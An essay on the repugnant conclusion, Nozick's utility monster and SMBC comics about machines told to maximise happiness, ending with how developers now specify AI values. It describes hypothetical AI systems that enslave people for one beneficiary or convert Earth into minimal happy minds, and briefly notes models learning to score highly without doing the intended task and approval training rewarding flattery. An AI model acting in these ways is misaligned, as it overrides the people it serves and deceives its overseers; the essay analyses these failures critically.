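No. 7150, from about mid-2024, compares a thousand blissful people with a trillion slightly happy ones. At the same levels of utility, the thousand have a total of 100,000 and the trillion have 10 billion. The SMBC Wiki transcript is machine-made and has some lines out of order, but the argument is clear enough. A character dismisses the conclusion as dumb, because a society of a trillion people would span the galaxy. If Einstein was one in a billion, that society would have a thousand Einsteins and would work out how to make brains blissful almost as soon as it wanted to. The thousand blissful people are too few for a complex division of labour, so they have no modern medicine or robust food supply and will soon suffer tragedy. The character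 calls the repugnant conclusion "an unstable equilibrium". The listener complains that economics in philosophy feels gross, and is told to grow up.

This changes Parfit's case without answering it. His utilities describe whole lives, including the effects of anything people invent during them. If the trillion discover bliss in time to enjoy it, their lives are better than barely worth living, and if the thousand meet with disaster, their lives are not blissful. Parfit can also rule out the Einsteins by replacing the trillion people with a vast number of mildly contented mice. On the total view, enough mice are still better than any number of blissful people.

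The complaint about the small society also depends on the strip's own numbers. Parfit's blissful population has at least ten billion members, enough to run hospitals and supply chains. A commenter on *What makes me the same person throughout my life?* (2017), a MetaFilter thread about Parfit, wondered why he chose ten billion and whether one billion would be enough. The formula works for any number, but a large one avoids the character's objection.

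The character does have a point about policy. Someone who accepts the total view won't necessarily recommend a vast and miserable population, because real population growth changes how people live and may bring more inventors. But whether a trillion people would prosper is an empirical question, and people with barely enough to live on often don't get the chance to do work like Einstein's.

The hovertext recommends Edmonds's biography of Parfit. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Parfit* retells one of its stories, in which Parfit and Sophia Moreau got stuck on a problem one afternoon and her phone rang at three the next morning. But according to Big Think, Parfit never made peace with the repugnant conclusion or found a way around it. Denying that extra people make the world better seems to imply that creating a happy life has no value. Capping the value of population means that a billion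 more happy lives count for almost nothing near the cap.

Another way out is to say that some things matter so much that no number of small benefits can outweigh them. LessWrong readers discussed a version of this in *murder as a victimless crime*, a thread about an earlier SMBC strip. The poster thought the strip restated "torture versus dust specks", which asks whether torturing one person could be better than putting a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. The poster also noted that some people would exempt death from the comparison because they consider it infinitely bad. A commenter asked why, in that case, anyone crosses a street instead of staying home and eating bland but healthy paste.

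*Utilitarianism wins outright part 8*, a defence of the repugnant conclusion, makes a similar argument about the length of a happy life. If an hour of enjoyment is above the cutoff and 59 minutes is below it, then a one-in-a-billion chance of giving one person the hour matters more than giving 59 minutes to infinitely many people. This is a serious problem for a sharp cutoff, and a vague cutoff may not be much easier to defend.

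The same post has a shorter argument. Most people agree that seven billion barely happy people are better than one very happy person. If the comparison is repeated a trillion times, $7 \times 10^{21}$ barely happy people are better than a trillion people with great lives. This works only if the values of the groups add together, which opponents of the total view deny. Many people probably prefer the seven billion because they picture the one very happy person alone on a planet, with nobody to talk to and no doctor.

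## Felix, the happy face and machines told to maximise happiness

Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in 1974. It is a single creature with a great deal of happiness, whereas the repugnant conclusion concerns a vast number of people who each have very little. If an apple gives most people one unit of pleasure and gives the monster a hundred, a utilitarian should give the monster the apple, and the next one too. Nozick thought utilitarianism seemed to require sending all of us into "the monster's maw".

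In SMBC no. 2569, from 2012, the utility monster is a man named Felix. A computer told to maximise happiness concludes that it should serve Felix, whose happiness compounds as he gets more. Everyone else works in chain gangs building pyramids for him, and suicide is forbidden. Felix is Latin for "happy", which several LessWrong readers admitted missing.

One of those readers thought the strip described real ancient societies, in which a divine ruler was considered more deserving than his subjects and better able to enjoy luxuries. But Nozick's argument depends on the monster really enjoying them more, which no pharaoh ever had to prove.

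### What the computer adds up

LessWrong's headline called the machine an average-utility maximiser. A commenter replied that it maximises average happiness times population, which is total happiness, and the difference matters a great deal for everyone other than Felix.

Suppose the computer has ten units of goods to share among ten people. Nine of them gain 1 unit of happiness from each unit of goods, and the tenth, Felix, gains 100. Anyone who gets no goods has zero happiness.

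| What the computer does | People left | Total happiness | Average happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everybody one unit | 10 | 109 | 10.9 |
| Gives Felix everything | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Gives Felix everything and removes the other nine | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both kinds of maximiser prefer the second row to the first. Only the average maximiser has a reason to go on to the third.

The total maximiser starts to care about the other nine once they can work. If a worker makes $k$ units of goods for Felix and suffers $m$ units of misery, keeping him alive changes the total by

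$$100k - m$$

So a total maximiser would keep a worker who makes a single unit as long as his misery is under 100 units. For an average maximiser with only Felix left, at 1,000, adding a worker raises the average only if $100k - m$ is more than 1,000. Even a worker who didn't suffer at all would have to make more than the ten units Felix started with. The chain gangs and the ban on suicide therefore suit a total maximiser, because keeping the workers alive can raise the total even if they are miserable.

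A LessWrong reader said the average maximiser would instead kill everyone whose death Felix wouldn't notice or mind, perhaps leaving a million people around him for company. The reader added that such solutions come easily to anyone who knows how Soviet factories exceeded their five-year plans.

The same reader suggested that a total maximiser would clone Felix. Whether cloning raises total happiness depends on how his happiness grows with the units he receives. If each unit gives him exactly 100 happiness, two Felixes with five units each have 1,000 between them, the same as one Felix with ten. If his returns diminish, so that $x$ units give him $100\sqrt{x}$, one Felix with ten units has about 316, while ten Felixes with one unit each have 1,000 in total. If his returns increase, so that $x$ units give him $100x^2$, one Felix with ten units has 10,000, while two with five each have only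 5,000 between them. As another commenter pointed out, the strip's Felix has increasing returns, so the computer should have one Felix and give him everything.

### Repairs and their costs

Some readers tried to keep adding up everyone's happiness while avoiding the problem Felix poses. One proposed measuring happiness as a percentage, so that nobody can be more than 100% happy. If we cap everyone at 100 units in the example above, Felix reaches the cap with his first unit of goods, and the computer gets the highest total, 109, by sharing the goods equally. But the other nine people get only 9 units of happiness from their nine units of goods, so a computer that can make people will replace them with copies of Felix and get 1,000.

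A cap also looks wrong if Felix's happiness really keeps growing. Another reader noted that if the value of a person's happiness levels off towards a limit, we would give up one person's unimaginable happiness to move someone else slightly closer to an ordinary level. Many people would accept that, but they would be making happiness count for less, even though Felix still has just as much of it.

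Another proposal was to normalise utilities by rescaling them so that each person's worst outcome is 0 and best outcome is 1. In the example, every unit of goods then adds 0.1, whoever gets it. This removes Felix's advantage, but it also removes the advantage of equality, because the total is 1 whether everyone gets a share or one person takes everything. The reader who proposed this mentioned a different drawback. Someone with a terror of spiders has a very low worst outcome, so a slice of cake moves them only a small way along their scale. The computer will give them less cake than people who like it just as much. The reader thought this was better than having utility monsters.

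A late commenter in the thread suggested optimising the worst case, which means always helping whoever is worst off. Felix would then have no special claim when somebody else was doing worse. But this rule allows a utility monster too, a person so badly off and so hard to help that each unit of goods barely improves his life. He would receive nearly everything until the others had sunk to his level.

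Derek Parfit objected to the idea of a utility monster because he didn't think we could conceive of its life, which would have to be millions of times as good as a very good human life to outweigh billions of people. In the LessWrong thread, somebody told a critic of Felix that his brain couldn't picture how happy Felix was. The critic replied that he didn't want the ability and was "perfectly ok with not caring about Felix that much".

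Such a life may be possible even though we fail to imagine it, and that failure is a good reason to distrust our reaction to it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021 that digital minds might get far more well-being from the same resources than we do, because they could run faster or feel more intense pleasure. They preferred to call such minds "super-beneficiaries".

### Felix and the dust specks

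A commenter called Thomas thought that many LessWrong readers were already committed to siding with Felix. In the "torture versus dust specks" problem, they had chosen fifty years of torture for one person over dust specks in the eyes of a vast number of people. If enough specks can outweigh torture, he argued, enough happiness for Felix can outweigh the enslavement of humanity.

At least two readers said they accepted the first trade and rejected the second. One replied that the cases have almost nothing in common, because the specks and the torture are both harms, whereas Felix's pleasure has to make up for other people's pain. Felix's case also has many people suffering for the sake of one, the reverse of the torture case. The same reader added that a society that rewarded Felixes would give everybody a reason to become one.

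Thomas answered the first of these points by changing the story so that every pyramid Felix doesn't get causes him a pain as slight as a speck of dust in the eye. Now there are harms on both sides, and if Felix can feel enough of these pains, anyone who simply adds up harms has to send humanity to build the pyramids. The point about incentives doesn't help much either, because it concerns side effects, and Thomas can stipulate that nobody else can become a Felix.

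His opponents can still be consistent, but they need a principle besides adding up pleasure and pain. They could hold that one mind can only suffer so much, so a trillion small pains in Felix amount to less than a trillion small pains in a trillion people. Or they could side with the majority, a rule that another reader observed allows the torture and also deposes Felix.

Readers in the thread then discussed whether tourists' enjoyment of real pyramids could justify the pain of the people who built them. One reader estimated 6.45 billion visitors to the Egyptian pyramids over 2,150 years and 6.9 million workers, or about 935 visitors per worker. Another thought tourism had grown exponentially and cut the visitor estimate to about a billion. Others pointed out that the Egyptian labourers had probably been paid, so the readers turned to the pyramids on which the Aztecs killed people.

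The most useful reply was that pleasures usually have substitutes. Tourists would like the Aztec pyramids just as much if nobody had died there, so their pleasure doesn't count in favour of the sacrifices. A competent maximiser would apply this to Felix too. It could put him in an illusory world full of pyramids, or stimulate the pleasure centres of his brain directly, which people on LessWrong call wireheading. One reader said the comic doesn't make much sense unless something stops the computer from doing this.

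### The happy face

The computer could also change how everyone else feels. A LessWrong reader suggested a drug that would make people happy for Felix, and compared it to the anaesthetic you would want if a surgeon had to amputate your hand. Another replied that this was a different story, because a machine allowed to change what people care about could leave Felix out and make everyone delighted that the laws of physics keep working.

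SMBC no. 5255, probably from spring 2019, goes further. In the machine-made transcript on SMBC Wiki, a happy face arrives one autumn and smiles down on everyone's failures. People enjoy seeing it so much that they agree at once when it asks to optimise them for happiness. "Basically any change would improve me!" somebody says. The smallest thing that can feel happiness and nothing else needs exactly 429 particles, and the happy face turns the Earth into copies of it. It starts with the Earth so that people won't be sad while it converts the sun, the moon and the planets. Then it leaves for Alpha Centauri, and when the rest of the universe is happy it will convert itself. The hovertext is "ever more in favor of this as a longterm policy".

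If the particles are atoms, the Earth would make about $3 \times 10^{47}$ of these creatures. That looks like the opposite of Felix, but the same instruction can lead to both. Suppose a machine has $R$ units of matter and can build minds that use $x$ units each and have happiness $f(x)$. It can build $R/x$ of them, so the total is

$$\frac{R}{x} \times f(x)$$

The machine should therefore choose the size that gives the most happiness per unit of matter, $f(x)/x$. That is one gigantic Felix if doubling a mind's matter always more than doubles its happiness, or the smallest mind that can be happy at all if returns diminish from the start. Human beings are unlikely to be the best size in either case, and they also need sleep, food and something to do.

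The happy face also needs a correct theory of what happiness is. Some effective altruists have pointed out that if happiness only means that a system has reached the state it aims at, then a machine that wants paperclips is happy when it makes them. An electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain" might count as happy too. If 429 particles can't feel anything, the happy face has destroyed everyone and produced no happiness. Someone who thinks only happiness has value can object to the strip for that reason alone. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine can also object that friendship, knowledge and everything else people care about are gone.

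In a strip from May 2018, transcribed on the SMBC Wiki page *Existence*, a character defends industrial farming by arguing that there would be millions fewer chickens without it. On the total view, this argument works only if a farmed chicken's life is better than no life, which is doubtful. The happy face avoids this problem because its creatures feel nothing bad. The chicken strip's hovertext suggests using a quantum computer to be "infinitely ethical in finite time".

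Unlike Felix's labourers, the people in the happy-face strip consented. So did those in no. 2286, which the LessWrong post *SMBC: dystopian objective function* describes as a slippery slope with consent at each step. The poster thought the strip evoked the horror of having one's values changed arbitrarily, and compared it to Greg Egan's story "Reasons to be Cheerful", in which a man can choose what makes him happy. A commenter found that story touching rather than chilling.

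When a procedure changes what people want, their agreement at each step proves less than it seems to, because the first four changes shaped the person who agrees to the fifth. A blogger discussing another SMBC strip asked a reader who said he would rather not be reprogrammed just to be happy whether he would still think so afterwards. Presumably he wouldn't, but the procedure would make him content whether or not it was a good idea, so his contentment can't be used to recommend it. Antidepressants also change how people feel about their lives, but unlike someone turned into 429 particles, patients can compare the two states and stop taking the pills.

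### Whose values?

In a strip that Shmi posted on LessWrong, aliens announce that every species should behave as ethically as possible. The human answer is something like "trying to maximize how happy everyone is". An alien finally reveals that its own highest form of behaviour is "smugly tolerating inferior species".

Shmi thought Weinersmith had "nailed it", but readers disagreed about the strip's point. One took it as an argument against hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain count, and not against utilitarianism in general. Another thought it was mostly about the typical mind fallacy, the mistake of assuming other minds work like one's own. A third said it was an argument against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. A fourth was angry that the human in the strip barely seems to understand utilitarianism, and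 said anything looks silly "when you get idiots to represent it".

The strip does little to undermine moral realism, since two species can disagree about ethics, as they could about astronomy, and one of them can be wrong. The second reading fits the dialogue best, because the human offers happiness as the goal for "everyone" without asking what the aliens care about. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences rather than pleasure could even include an alien's wish to be smug.

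The alien's ethics would also be safer for anyone who has to live near a much more powerful being. A being with that ethics would look down on them but leave them alone, whereas the happy face takes them apart despite wishing them well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a way to avoid choosing a theory of value in advance. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer, and act on that. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whose volition this would be, since somebody has to decide how much weight each person gets. If stronger wishes count for more, Felix can outvote everybody else because his wishes are enormously strong. If everyone's wishes count the same however strong they are, the designers have normalised utilities, so the person with the phobia gets less cake.

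Giving machines people's existing values isn't obviously safe either. In the hovertext of the strip "Align", Weinersmith recommends a race to "create new bigotries faster than they can learn to live in harmony". This reads like a plan to protect humanity by keeping the machines too hostile to one another to unite. Prejudice is a human value in the sense that many people have had it, but hardly anyone who wants AI to share human values means that one.

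### How developers give instructions now

The hovertext of SMBC's *Specify* (2026) predicts that jokes about "how it's hard to operationalize good values" will be really funny once the T-1000s, the killer robots of *Terminator 2*, start rolling out. The joke is much older than computers. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, recalls Tithonus, who received immortality without youth, and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetched water until the house flooded. The trouble in both stories comes from the gap between the stated wish and the intended one.

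Felix is only partly a story of that kind. If his computer's designers wanted a pleasant life for everybody, they worded the order badly, and better communication would solve the problem. But if they were convinced utilitarians who meant exactly what they said, the computer has done what they intended, and the mistake is in their theory.

Developers have worked mainly on the first. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, doesn't give them a quantity to maximise. The October 2026 version lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value. When instructions don't cover a situation, the model has to use judgment, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight.

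The most dated thing in these strips is the machine that takes one sentence literally and rearranges the world to fit it. A model that behaved as this document describes would not organise chain gangs. It would treat the order to maximise happiness as evidence of what somebody wanted, and hardly anybody wants to spend their life building pyramids for Felix. Harm minimisation and human agency would also count against the plan.

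A list of five values doesn't specify how much honesty a model should give up for how much care, so the difficulty of saying what one means has partly moved into training. Much of the feedback in training consists of scores, and a model can learn to score highly without doing what its developers meant to measure. This resembles the mistake of Felix's computer, except that the developers may not find out what the model has learned until it behaves badly.

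The happy face's way of getting permission is also still a worry. It makes people feel good about themselves for a while, and then they agree to whatever it proposes. Training a model on people's approval similarly rewards flattery. Respecting human agency does little to protect people who say yes to everything, so a good assistant would have to treat "any change would improve me" as a reason to ask more questions.

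The disagreement about whose values to use also carries over. The Model Spec tells models to serve what people value, but people value different things, and a single company draws the boundaries. An assistant can often avoid the problem by helping each user with their own projects, but not when a government asks which of two policies is better and each would make some people richer and others poorer. Somebody then has to decide how to compare the gains with the losses, and adding them up is still the obvious method. If some AI systems can be happy, they might also be the super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom described. A government that added up everyone's well-being would then have to decide how much of its budget should go to them.
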